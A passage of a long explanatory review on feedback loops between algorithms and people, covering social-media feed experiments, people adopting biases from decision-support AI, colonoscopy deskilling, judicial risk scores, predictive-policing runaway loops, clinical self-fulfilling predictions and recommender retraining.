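These results agree with what happened on X when the algorithm was switched off, and they don't contradict what happened when it was switched on. One of the X researchers told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that earlier work had taken the algorithm away from people who might have used it for years. Finding no effect from removal is compatible with either a permanent influence or none. Nyhan and colleagues tested only a reduction in like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and warned that an increase might polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them. They called for longer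 experiments and experiments on new users. They did check whether the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook, and found no sign that it did.

The outcome measures differ too. Gauthier and colleagues measured whether opinions moved to the right, while Nyhan and colleagues scored how consistent people's issue positions were with their own ideology. If everyone moved slightly to the right, conservatives would become more consistent and liberals less so, and the two changes could cancel out. The Meta experiments could therefore have missed any general rightward shift like the one found on X.

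Studies that paid people to leave Facebook offer some support for the idea that followed accounts preserve the effect. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment, and that in 2020 it reduced reported votes for Trump, though that result missed the researchers' own threshold for significance. Leaving a platform removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm, but it also removes friends' posts, advertisements and the time spent scrolling, so these studies don't isolate what the accounts contribute.

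### Twenty-three minutes of slanted recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feed can change opinions in a single sitting rather than over seven weeks. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants used a copy of YouTube's interface for about 23 minutes on average. They began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the "balanced" system, and three did in the "slanted" system.

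Unlike most experiments on people, this one contained a closed loop, because each choice determined the next recommendations, but the loop was weak. If people in the slanted system chose at random, 75 percent of their first choices would match the side of the opening video, then 62.5, 56 and 53 percent of their second, third and fourth choices. The excess over 50 percent halves with each choice, so the loop's gain is 0.5. Over four choices, choosing at random would produce an average of about 12 percentage points more matching videos than in the balanced system. The actual difference was 12 points for conservatives and 6 for liberals.

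Slanted recommendations changed what people watched much more than they changed their policy views. Liu and colleagues scored those views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) immediately after the session. The recommendations had a detectable effect on views in only one of the first three experiments, where they moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably.

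Some viewers also limited their own exposure. In the gun control experiment, moderates who started with a conservative video watched 4.9 minutes less when the recommendations were slanted. In one of the minimum wage experiments, moderates who started with a liberal video watched 7.3 minutes more when the recommendations were slanted. Liu and colleagues suggest that their "moderates" leaned somewhat liberal, so the conservative videos may have put them off.

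The fourth experiment showed 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their views. Whether the videos were liberal or conservative had some effect on moderates, so a single sitting can shift opinions a little.

These findings do not contradict the X result, because the exposures differ so much in length. Median use in another experiment on X was 19 minutes a day. At that rate, seven weeks would total almost 16 hours, about 40 times as long as the average session in Liu and colleagues' study. The researchers caution that months or years of recommendations could still have an effect. Their recommendations also were not based on a person's viewing history, so they did not test how a feed that adapts to someone over time might influence them.

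### A week with fewer hostile posts

That other experiment changed established users' feelings toward the other party in a week, in both directions. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reported it in 2024 in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used X during the 2024 presidential campaign with a browser extension that could reorder their algorithmic feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down the feed for one randomly assigned group and inserted extra ones for another.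 Each group had its own control group.

The first group saw 91 percent fewer of these posts over the next seven days. In a survey the day after, they rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did on a 0 to 100 scale. The second group saw 23 percent more hostile posts and rated the opposing party 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate these effects with about three years of change in US affective polarisation.

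Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys in the feed itself. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more. The researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the final survey, which they take as a sign that the change in anger was short-lived. But in that survey they asked how often people had felt these emotions on social media over the past week, which may miss brief anger. They did not survey people again later, so it is unclear how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

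These results limit what one can infer from the asymmetry on X. People who already used the algorithmic feed did respond to the extension, but it removed nearly all of one kind of post. Switching to the chronological feed is a much less targeted change. In the audit with synthetic accounts, the algorithmic feed contained 32 percent more polarising posts than the chronological one, so the switch would remove only about a quarter of them.

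This difference in dose doesn't explain why switching the algorithm *on* left affective polarisation unchanged. The 32 percent increase in polarising posts is comparable to the 23 percent increase in hostile posts that cooled feelings in a week, although the two studies defined such posts differently. The experiments therefore seem to conflict. One possible reason is that Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarisation with party identification, which rarely changes, into a single index. Another is that Piccardi and colleagues selected people who saw a fair amount of politics and studied them during an election campaign. The reranking estimates are also imprecise. Both confidence intervals come within 0.2 degrees of zero, so the true effects could be much smaller.

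## How quickly people adopt a decision-support system's judgements

A decision-support system gives advice and leaves the decision to a person. For example, a program may mark a possible growth on a doctor's screen, or give a judge a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. People may follow the advice in the case at hand, an effect that ends when the system is turned off. They may also start to judge new cases as the system would, before seeing its advice or when there is none. In laboratory experiments, this second effect appeared after a few dozen to a few hundred cases. It can outlast the system, and it can spread further if a company trains its next system on people's decisions.

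### How a small bias grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1 percent of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers then answered "more sad" for 65.3 percent of 300 new groups.

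The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy, with only 63 percent correct. When answers are hard to predict from the faces, a network can reduce its errors by leaning towards the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training networks on two artificial sets of answers, both 53 percent "more sad". The network trained on otherwise accurate answers reproduced their 3-point bias, while the one trained on otherwise random answers responded "more sad" every time.

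Another 50 people then judged 150 groups of faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. For the next 300 groups, in six blocks of 50, they answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in 33 percent of the cases where the network disagreed. The share of "more sad" among their first answers also rose, from 50.7 percent in the first block to 61.4 percent in the last, or about 2 points per block. By the last block, they had adopted about three quarters of the network's bias.

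At ten seconds per judgement, 300 judgements take 50 minutes. If people learn at the same rate from real cases, a professional who handles 20 cases a day would need three working weeks to learn as much.

Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. These people studied 100 of the original answers and then judged new faces, answering "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. The next participants saw their answers and did not become detectably more biased. But this comparison combines two differences, because the network was more biased than the people and participants also knew that it was an AI. The researchers therefore ran two further versions in which they misled participants about the source of the answers:

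| Source of the advice | What participants were told | Switched when the advice disagreed | "More sad" first answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11% | No significant rise (average 51.5%) |

Labelling answers as coming from an AI or from other people had a large effect on whether participants switched their own answers. Both the label and the real source affected how much bias participants learned. When they believed that other people's answers came from an AI, they ended up about as biased as those answers.

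People also learned from an accurate system. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving from left to right. They did 30 trials alone and then 30 with each of three algorithms. One algorithm overestimated by 25 points on average, and while using it, people's own overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In follow-up groups of 50, each of which used only one algorithm for five blocks, the learned bias grew by about 1 point per block and the gain in accuracy by about 0.8 points.

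By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the biased and accurate algorithms influenced people equally strongly, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. The follow-up group with the biased algorithm adopted about a fifth of its bias, far less than people adopted from the network that judged faces, perhaps because an error of 25 points is easier to notice.

A final experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of financial managers, 85 percent of the images showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32 percent of the time before viewing the generated images and 38 percent afterward. A control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no such increase.

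### One pass round the loop

In the experiment with faces, one group's judgements shaped the network, which then shaped a second group's judgements. This comes close to a closed loop, but the cycle ran only once, and the network stayed the same while the second group used it. The rise from block to block therefore shows people moving towards the judgements of an unchanging network, not a bias that grows through feedback.

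The published figures allow a rough estimate of the loop gain, the factor by which a full cycle multiplies the bias. The network multiplied the original bias by about five, from 3.1 points to 15.3. The second group adopted 41 percent of the network's bias on average over the six blocks, and 75 percent in the last block. Training a new network on that group's first answers would have given a loop gain of about 2 using the average, or 3.7 using the last block. With a network that multiplies bias by five, the gain exceeds 1 whenever people adopt more than a fifth of the network's bias.

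This estimate is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the first group's bias runs from 1 to 6 points, and at 6 points the lower estimate of the gain would be barely above 1. The factor of five also depends on how noisy the answers are. A network trained on nearly accurate answers did not enlarge the bias, so even people who adopted three quarters of its bias would have passed on less bias than they received.

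### Errors that remain when the system is off

Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the learned bias lasts. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this over a short period in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Their participants diagnosed a fictional disease from images of 2,500 dark and light cells by deciding which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 images and wrong advice on the other ten, which all had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones.

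In an experiment with 199 people, those who used an AI misclassified 35 percent of the ten images that the AI got wrong, compared with 6 percent for people working alone. The AI group's error rate was higher on the last five of these images than on the first five, so people followed the AI more as they gained experience with it. Everyone then classified 25 images without help. The group that had used the AI still misclassified 18 percent of the images with a 40/60 split of dark and light cells, compared with 5 percent in the other group. It also tended to repeat the AI's error on a new kind of image with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

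In the next experiment, errors hardly declined after the AI was removed. People who classified 40 images with the AI and then 40 without it misclassified 37 percent of the 40/60 images in the first phase and 33 percent in the second, although they had seen only ten wrong recommendations. Others worked alone first, to test whether practice would protect them. Their error rate still rose from 7 percent alone to 37 percent with the AI. Around four in five participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing that a system makes mistakes is not enough to stop people from copying them.

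People may need time to start paying full attention again after relying on advice, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Vicente and Matute discuss both explanations and favour the second for the later experiment, because errors did not fall steadily, as they should have if people were slowly readjusting. The way people classified the new, evenly mixed images also points to a learned rule.

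The same researchers replicated the effect in three new experiments (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). The online versions took about 14 minutes, so people can pick up an error from an AI and continue making it without the AI in that time. The experiments also tested warnings. In one, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on the critical images from about 30 to 17 percent while the AI was on, and from about 28 to 14 percent after it was off. In another, people who had read the warning still made more errors than people who never had the AI. All the warnings came at the start, so the experiments cannot show whether a later warning would have worked less well.

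In both papers, the phase without AI immediately followed the phase with it. The 2023 paper describes the influence as long-term, but the experiments show only that it lasts for minutes. The participants were students and online volunteers without relevant expertise, doing an unfamiliar task that involved no real patients.

### Experienced doctors with and without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect among experts over several months. They followed 19 doctors in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the doctors' four centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, which was on for some days and off for others. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma,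 a growth that can turn into cancer.

In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. During the second period, the doctors averaged only about 39 colonoscopies each with the AI, not counting an initial familiarisation period. If the AI caused the decline, it took relatively few procedures, although each one involves many separate judgements.

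The main difficulty is that more than the use of AI changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study nearly doubled. Doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The decline persisted after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Zhou also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

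The results with AI are also hard to interpret. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, more than they found without it but less than they had found before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may therefore have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But both second-period rates would also be lower if the second group of patients had fewer adenomas.

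The Polish study does not show what happens after a system is withdrawn, because its doctors never stopped using the AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using an AI system, while using it and after giving it up. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before the AI and 27.2 percent after it. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent after they stopped using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before.

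Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary, occurring while doctors switched between working with and without AI and fading once they stopped using it. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The trial also left out smaller polyps, which might be the ones that doctors start to miss.

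A third study found no decline in unaided detection after the AI was introduced either. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies, and unaided detection improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. However, some of the researchers had helped develop the system, and ordinary gains in experience over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence that people adopt a system's errors in the laboratory is therefore much stronger than the evidence that doctors lose skill by using AI at work.

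### Early errors and first impressions

Vicente and Matute usually kept the AI's mistakes out of the first few images because they expected people who saw it fail early to stop trusting it. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) had tested this idea in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*. Their participants reviewed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals that a simulated AI had named, 19 correctly and 21 incorrectly. Everyone saw the same pictures, but some people saw all the correct names first and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology for at least a year at university, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

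The order of the AI's correct answers and errors mattered only to people with expertise. Their trust started high and fell if they saw the correct answers first, but it started low and rose only slightly if they saw the errors first, even though the AI was right about every picture towards the end. Of the 27 people with expertise who saw the errors first, eleven said they had never trusted the AI and five said their trust had fallen over time. One noticed the improvement but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. This group also gave lower estimates of the AI's overall accuracy than those with expertise who saw the correct answers first.

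Unlike in Pólya's urn, order mattered here, since people who saw the same 40 answers in a different order formed different opinions of the system. Participants rated their trust after every five pictures, eight times in all. Their first impressions formed within about 20 pictures, because after that the AI began to improve for the people who had seen its errors first.

The novices trusted the AI too much whether its mistakes came early or late, probably because they could not recognise them. A bad start can therefore put off only users who notice it. Early errors may be more dangerous for novices, who can copy them without losing trust in the system.

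Nourani and colleagues measured trust and perceived accuracy, not whether people then followed the AI's advice, but Vicente and Matute cite other studies in which people who saw a system fail early followed it less. The order in the insect experiment was also extreme, since few real systems make all their mistakes in one unbroken run. But the participants had to keep reviewing pictures after they lost trust. Real users can stop consulting a system, and then they won't see it improve, so a bad first impression might last longer outside the laboratory.

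### When experience reduces reliance

Experience can also lead people to use advice less, even when their early experience with it wasn't bad. In the working paper *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied judges who received scores predicting whether people convicted of serious crimes would reoffend. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. Over time, however, judges appeared to use the scores less. The researchers found no robust evidence that the change in sentences reduced reoffending.

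Judges may have departed from the advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that judges deviated from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they were pursuing goals besides the one the tool was built for. A participant who classifies cell images, by contrast, has only one goal, to answer correctly, and no established way of working to return to.

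Low use can mean that people never adopted a tool, in which case it isn't evidence of how reliance changes with experience. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in a US state that had introduced a different sentencing tool. Many judges routinely ignored it, and some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it.

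Advice can still have a large effect on judges when it changes the consequences of a mistake. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. Albright attributes this to judges being less exposed to blame if they follow the algorithm and the defendant goes on to commit a crime. Judges can rely on recommendations in this way without changing how they assess defendants, so the reliance could begin with the first recommendation and end as soon as the recommendations stop.

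## What happens when a system is retrained on data it has shaped

A judge who stops consulting risk scores can go back to deciding cases as before, but the decisions made with the scores stay in the court's files. If a company trains its next model on those files, the old model's influence carries over into the new one. One cycle can take a day in police software that updates overnight, but it takes at least six months if the model predicts six-month survival. Nearly all the evidence on how the loop develops comes from simulations.

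### Patrols that create their own evidence

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can send patrols there. It learns from police records, which leave out any crime that no resident reported and no officer saw. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, in 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived. They built the estimate from a national health survey and a simulated population with the city's demographics. Estimated drug use varied little across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

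Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor, for every day of 2011. The algorithm borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for the same place. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This run involved no feedback, because the patrols did not change the crime records. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added feedback by increasing recorded crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The forecasts for targeted and untargeted places then moved further apart than they had without the added crimes.

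The 20 percent is an assumption, and the estimate of drug use is based on where people live, which may not be where they use or sell drugs. But HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from Lum's research group, points out that the loop does not depend on that estimate. Even if the police started with a representative record, the extra crimes they found in targeted places would make it unrepresentative.

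Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the mechanism with a version of Pólya's urn. Each ball represents a crime discovered in the past, and its colour shows the district. Every day, one officer visits a district with a probability equal to that district's share of the balls, and a ball of its colour is added only if the officer discovers a crime. If two districts have the same crime rate, the patrols settle at a random split, as in the ordinary urn. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, all patrols eventually go to the district with the higher rate, although a split proportional to the crime rates would send only 52 percent of them there.

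One round shows both the problem and the paper's correction. Suppose district A has a crime rate of 10 percent and district B one of 11 percent, but A starts with 90 percent of the recorded discoveries because police used to concentrate on it. The city sends out 1,000 patrols in proportion to that record:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Chance that a patrol discovers a crime | 10% | 11% |
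| New discoveries | 90 | 11 |
| Share of these that the correction discards | 90% | 10% |
| Discoveries added to the record | 9 | 9.9 |

Without the correction, B supplies only 11 percent of the new discoveries, so the record barely changes even though B has more crime. The correction discards each discovery with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to its district. The remaining discoveries are in the same ratio as the crime rates, 10 to 11, but the correction discards four fifths of the data in this example. Ensign and colleagues note that one could instead keep every discovery and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

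Mathematically, B eventually takes over, but very slowly when the rates are this close. The ratio of B's discoveries to A's grows on average only with the eleventh root of B's total, so for B to catch up from a 10 percent share, its record would have to grow about 31 billion-fold. Even if each district started with ten discoveries, a single officer making one visit a day would take nearly 800 years to bring B's share to two thirds. The practical danger when crime rates are nearly equal is therefore that an unfair starting record persists.

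Larger differences in crime and a shorter memory speed up the loop. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The urn lost 1 percent of its balls daily, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Matching patrols to crime would have sent 56.7 percent of them to the busier district, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending all patrols there. By a rough calculation from these figures, the ratio of patrols between the districts doubles about every nine months once the starting records have faded. Removing balls keeps their number small, so each new discovery counts for more, although the researchers report similar results without removal.

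Crimes that residents report are outside the feedback loop because they don't depend on where patrols go. Giving these reports the same weight as crimes discovered by patrols reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. The paper's formula gives the busier district about 60 percent of patrols, which is three percentage points too many. This calculation assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally reliably.

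Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol's own algorithm for a year, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of records. Across 300 runs, the split of patrols varied widely and did not settle at the right value. With the correction, it still fluctuated, but around the right value.

These simulations all assume that patrols don't deter crime. If patrols prevented enough crime to reduce the number of discoveries, the loop could become balancing. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. That assumption would fail if they searched people more aggressively in some districts than in others.

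### Predictions that change the patient's record or outcome

If hospital software wrongly flags a patient as having a condition and the doctor accepts the label, the mistake can enter the record, and the next model learns from it that such patients have the condition. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop with intensive care data in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*. When clinicians accepted every prediction, the false positive rate (the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags) grew "uncontrollably" with the number of updates, which did not happen without the feedback loop.

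A simplified example shows why doctors' trust in the model matters. Suppose each new model reproduces the labels in its training data and also wrongly flags a tenth of the patients labelled healthy. If doctors accept every label, the false positive rate rises from 10 percent to 19 and then 27, and passes 50 percent with the seventh model. If they accept only half of the false alarms, it levels off at about 18 percent. Reaching the seventh model could take weeks or years, depending on how often the system is retrained.

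Some predictions also change what happens to the patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses as its main example a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of the side effects. The hospital gives radiotherapy only to patients who a model predicts will survive for six months. People with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they no longer get it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients it would have helped die earlier without it, as the model predicted.

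In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70 percent of the slow group and 50 percent of the fast group survived for six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow group, but only 30 percent of the fast group survive without it. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. After the hospital starts using the model, its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

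Checking the model's calibration would show that it predicted 50 percent survival for the fast group, but only 30 percent survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with two groups of patients, that a model calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved decisions, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment makes no difference.

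The paper covers a single deployment. If the hospital retrained the model, the discrepancy would disappear, as it did for the bank whose interest rates caused defaults, but the fast group would still get no radiotherapy. Each cycle in this example takes at least six months, because the hospital has to wait to see who survives.

A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis up to six hours ahead. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Suppose the risk is 40 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it. A model retrained on the treated patients will predict 10 percent. If doctors then stop giving such patients early treatment, the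 risk returns to 40 percent, and the next retrained model will predict 40 percent again. Each retraining reverses the previous one, as in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a prediction that always defeats itself.

The same effect can lead a hospital to abandon a useful model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if doctors begin treating high-risk patients who previously went untreated, a fall in AUC can mean that the treatment is working. Whether a change in AUC is good or bad therefore depends on whom doctors treated earlier and on whether the predicted outcome is desirable.

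Field evidence on these clinical loops is thin. The 2022 review *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that researchers have developed and tested updating methods mainly on research databases, where predictions don't affect treatment. Developers of SPARRA, a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland, encountered the problem when they built its fourth version, because family doctors could already see risk scores from the third. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* acknowledges that doctors may have acted on those scores and so affected the data for the new version.

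CHARTwatch, which warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse, is one of the few working systems for which the effect of such retraining has been estimated numerically. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimates that data contamination from clinicians' responses changes the model's AUC by less than 2 percent per retraining, but that the changes add up over time. The estimate is based on clinicians' perceptions and actions and on the model's parameters, not on an observed decline across successive models. Removing patients whose outcomes the warnings may have affected could reduce the contamination. Hospitals would need to know who those patients are, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends keeping track of them.

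### When people correct the model

Retraining a model on people's decisions can improve it if they fix more of its mistakes than they copy. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) plots how well people perform with a model against how well the model performs alone. The next model, trained on those people's decisions, should be better than the current one if they outperform it and worse if they underperform it. Performance stops changing when the two are equal, which may be far from the best possible performance. A company that judges its diagnostic model by how often it agrees with doctors can't tell a good stopping point from a bad one, because the doctors may be wrong.

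To estimate such a curve, Sühr and colleagues asked 1,408 people to solve ten knapsack problems each, all with known best answers. For each problem, people had three minutes to choose from 18 items to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72 and 92 percent of the best possible value. People with the worst model reached 89.4 percent of the best possible value, slightly below the 90.9 percent of people working alone, though that difference could be due to chance. People with the best model reached 92.6 percent.

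All six models in the study learned from perfectly solved problems. The researchers observed people's responses but did not retrain any model on them. Instead, they inferred what a sequence of retrainings would do, assuming that each new model would exactly match the performance of the people it learned from. Under that assumption, a company that started with the worst model could train a second one on its users' answers that reached about 89 percent, and later versions would settle at about 92 percent.

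On these assumptions the loop is strongly balancing. A 20-point gap between the worst and best models left a gap of only about 3 points between their users, which implies a gain of roughly 0.16 per retraining. The rough estimate from Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces was 2 or more. The difference is likely due in part to feedback. Participants in the knapsack study could see the total value of their own solution and the model's, while participants in the faces experiment got no indication of whether a group of faces was really more sad. Even so, knapsack participants sometimes submitted a solution worth less than the model's suggestion. Bonuses of up to 20 pence per percentage point did not improve performance among people working alone. Doctors making a diagnosis have no running total to check, so the low gain may not carry over to medicine.

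### Recommenders that learn from their own audience

A common concern about recommenders is that retraining makes different people's choices more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes who each chose one item per round. Ten new items were added every round. One version of the recommender trained once, after 50 rounds. The other started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the next 90 on all the choices so far.

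In a simulation, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how many of their items overlapped. Their benchmark was the overlap if everyone received ideal recommendations. When the system was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than the benchmark and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, choices became more alike than the benchmark under every algorithm except random recommendation, and the excess kept growing with each cycle without making users better off. Users who benefited less from the recommendations generally made choices more like those of the user they were paired with. Users' tastes never changed, so the convergence came entirely from what the system showed them and what it learned from their choices.

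Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started instead from a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. They simulated 20 rounds in which users accepted some recommendations and the system retrained on the enlarged set of ratings. All three algorithms they tested recommended popular films increasingly often. The recorded preferences of men and women also converged, mainly because women's moved towards those of the original population. Men had supplied three quarters of the ratings, so the films they had rated were more likely to appear in everyone's recommendations.

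Some of this convergence follows from how the simulation works. Simulated users were more likely to accept films near the top of the list, whatever their own tastes, so popular recommendations were bound to change their profiles. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the recorded preferences changed, which does not necessarily mean that real viewers' tastes would.

Neither team reports how many rounds it took for choices to become more alike. The convergence built up during the simulations, and a round has no fixed length in calendar time. At Pinterest's pace of two retrainings a week, 20 rounds would take ten weeks and 90 would take about ten months. But Chaney and colleagues' simulated users made only one choice between retrainings, while a real user might watch hundreds of videos.

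The amount of old data also affects the speed. By Mansoury and colleagues' formula, if new choices make up a given share of the record, the record's average popularity moves that share of the way toward the average popularity of the recommendations. If each of the 6,040 users added one film to the million existing ratings, the average would move only 0.6 percent of the way. It would move much faster at a new service with little history. It would also move much faster at a service that trained only on recent data, for the same reason that forgetting speeds up the policing loop.

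### When amplification stays bounded

Fresh data from outside the loop can limit how far a bias grows, even if retraining continues forever. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider an image-tagging model that developers retrain on photos from the internet. In each round, people tag *m* new photos by hand and the current model tags another *k*. If a newly trained model is never more than δ more biased than its training data, its bias can never exceed the original human bias by more than

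$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The limit is 5δ when the model supplies 80 percent of the new tags and 2δ when it supplies half. These values come from the earlier formula for a steady outside influence, *b*/(1 − *G*), where *b* is δ and the gain *G* is the model's share of the tags. The gain stays below 1 because people always supply some of the tags.

The size of δ depends on how the model handles uncertainty. A model that always picks the most likely tag exaggerates the more common one, much as the network in Glickman and Sharot's experiment did. Suppose two thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing distinguishes the two groups. This model labels all the women nurses. A model that picks tags at random in proportion to the training data keeps the share at two thirds, so retraining adds no bias.

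Taori and Hashimoto tested the limit in simulated retraining. In one test, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80 percent of new labels coming from the model, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points, and its overall accuracy had improved because it had more data. Another test covered activities, such as cooking, in which about 70 percent of the people shown were women. The first model labelled 90 percent of these people female, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97 percent, so most of the distortion came from the first training, before any feedback. In this test, δ was so large that the limit was above 100 percent and ruled nothing out.

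In the third test, a small language model, GPT-2, completed sentences and then retrained on data that included its own completions. When it chose words with some randomness, the average number of quotation marks in its text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the formula's limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model, and the guarantee fails if later models depart further from their training data than the first did. Training the model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data, lowered the final figure to 0.8 but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

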